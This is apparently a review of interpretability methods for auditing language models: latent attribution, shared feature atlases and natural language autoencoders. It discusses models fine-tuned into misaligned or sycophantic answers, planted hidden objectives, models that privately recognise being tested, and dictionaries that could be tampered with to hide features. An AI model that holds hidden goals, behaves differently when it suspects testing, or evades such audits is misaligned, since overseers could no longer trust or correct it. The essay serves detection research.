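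To measure how much a latent contributed to an answer, one could move the activation to its average position along the latent's direction and see how much less likely the answer becomes. With two million latents, this would take far too many runs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore estimate the effect from the gradient, which a single calculation gives for all latents. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the latent's direction. Let g be the gradient of the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. The latent's attribution is

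−(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Suppose that moving one unit along d lowers the loss of a bad answer by 0.2, so g · d is −0.2, and that the activation is 3 units above average in this direction. The attribution is 0.6, meaning that without the extra 3 units, the loss would rise by about 0.6 and the answer's probability would fall by about 45%. The activation is the same for a good answer to the same prompt, so only the gradient differs. If g · d is −0.05 for the good answer, its attribution is 0.15. The difference of 0.45 suggests that the latent makes the bad answer more likely relative to the good one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average such differences over the tokens of each prompt and over many pairs of answers. The estimate can be poor if the gradient changes a lot between a and ā.

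They tried this on a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave on other subjects too, and on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the largest differences and tested them by steering. More of these changed the behaviour than did the 100 latents chosen by the older method, and their average effect was larger.

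The same latent ranked first for both models. Steering a well-behaved model towards it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than steering towards any other latent that Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested. They call it the "provocative" feature because political argument activates it most and steering towards it produces aggressive, inflammatory answers. An auditor would have had little reason to guess that bad health advice and excessive agreement shared such a cause.

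However, Dupre la Tour and Mossing already knew about both behaviours, so their experiments test whether latents can explain misconduct, not whether they can reveal it. The method also ignores the SAE's encoder, so a latent can get a high attribution on a prompt that doesn't activate it. They compared their latents with random ones and with those from the older method, but not with a plain direction made from good and bad answers, so the experiments don't show an advantage over simpler tools.

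### Comparing a new model with familiar ones

A dictionary for a single model has no way to indicate which of its latents are unusual, and its labels are of little use for the next model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose to share one dictionary, which they call an atlas, among several models. It works as follows:

1. They run the same text through four reference models. One encoder combines the four activations into a single sparse code z, with 65,536 latents.
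2. Each reference model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from z. Researchers label the latents once.
3. To audit a new model, they run the same text through it and the four reference models. They keep the encoder fixed and fit only a new decoder D, which rebuilds the new model's activation h as Dz.
4. They train a second, smaller SAE on the residual h − Dz, the part that the shared latents can't rebuild.

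For example, if all the models represent French text, the atlas should contain a latent for it. If only the new model has a secret preference for one brand of dessert, that preference should end up in the residual, where there are fewer other features for the latents to represent.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's view that the planets move in epicycles, and to advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual latents by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on other transcripts. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. In Mistral, the best matching latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary shared by two models. Suppressing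 the top six residual directions reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none and left the control answers unaffected. Wu and Che caution that such edits can make answers generic.

The improvement in rank would save an auditor little time, since anyone who read the top 20 labels would find the objective with all three methods. The ranking also needed transcripts of the planted behaviour, so it does not test whether an auditor could find a behaviour that nobody has seen. The residual contains whatever the atlas fails to reconstruct, and most of that may be harmless. When Wu and Che left Qwen out of the reference models, the atlas failed to explain 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations, compared with 53% when they included it. Conversely, a fault common to all four reference models would be in the atlas and so look normal.

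Without planting anything in Qwen, Wu and Che also found a group of residual latents about emergency powers, media suspensions and public order. When they suppressed these latents, the share of answers to the selected prompts that justified policies by law and order instead of individual rights fell from 100% to 42%. They treat this as a difference between Qwen and four Western-trained models. The same latents might not have stood out against other reference models.

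### Descriptions in sentences instead of latents

The tool that did best in the repeat of Marks's game was Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder, which replaces the sparse code with ordinary text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a written description, and the other, the reconstructor, turns that description into an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

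This error doesn't depend on whether the description is readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance after the first stage and 60–80% by the end.

Agents with this tool could find the hidden objective without access to the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. A typical agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the verbaliser to the answer, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. In a separate check, some descriptions named the Oxford study. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so it had already learned from the invented documents. An SAE doesn't have that advantage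 because it starts from random weights.

The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The researchers knew which layer to use because earlier work had located the concept there, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model might have to try several. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. That seems reasonable, but it may have favoured tools that read activations. The descriptions helped agents find the cause of the symptoms, but did not help them find significantly more symptoms.

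Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to look for test awareness in Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as aware if any description indicated a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations counted as aware, and both were about designing tests. The measure also fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic. As expected, it rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered against it.

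The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction can show that a description picks out the right activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. They imagine an activation that occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a description that mentions these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the reconstruction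 would be just as good even if the claim about softening bad news were false.

Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection to the results on test awareness. A part of the activation that responds to artificial-looking prompts would also change when researchers make prompts more realistic, even if the model has no belief about whether it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. But they think such checks are missing for hidden goals and deception in real models, where nobody knows the truth.

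Their point about the reconstruction score is correct, but auditors can sometimes check a suspected cause without knowing the truth in advance. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker long before it switched languages. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. A developer might trace a hidden goal the same way if it came from identifiable training data, but an outside auditor without access to that data could not.

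Šekrst and Geld suggest that auditors test a sample of claims about what an activation does by changing the activation and watching the model's behaviour. They also want reports to separate these claims from words that only identify an activation, and to state how often checkable claims are false. An SAE's labels need similar tests, but its encoder is a simple calculation. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things the activation doesn't contain.

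Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute to train and run. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor can run an SAE on much longer transcripts and use the verbaliser only on the most interesting parts. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

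### Who can look, and whose dictionary they use

Anyone with enough computing power can read an open model's activations, but for most leading commercial models, the developer decides who may do so. The best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison work without activations, but the auditor must be able to supply raw text or choose the opening words of an answer, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

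An auditor who can read activations still needs a dictionary of features, and training a large one takes a lot of compute. Reusing an existing dictionary takes less, but Goodfire's fit the original Llama and not the 56 altered models. An atlas spreads the work of labelling over many models, but the auditor has to run every reference model as well as the new one.

For a closed model, the developer may be the only one who can supply this kind of evidence. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, chose the latents to suppress, set the steering strength and published the results. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments without Anthropic's help, because the model's weights are not public.

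An auditor who uses the developer's dictionary has to trust its training data as well as its labels. In Marks's game, agents failed when they used an SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. A developer could leave out similarly important text by accident, and the dictionary might still reconstruct ordinary activations well. A developer who wanted to hide something could also omit latents or give them misleading labels, and researchers have shown that someone can tamper with a dictionary.

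An auditor with access to activations could test the developer's labels on new text and repeat the steering experiments. Training a second dictionary on different text could also reveal latents missing from the first. An auditor who receives only a list of latents and labels can't do any of this.
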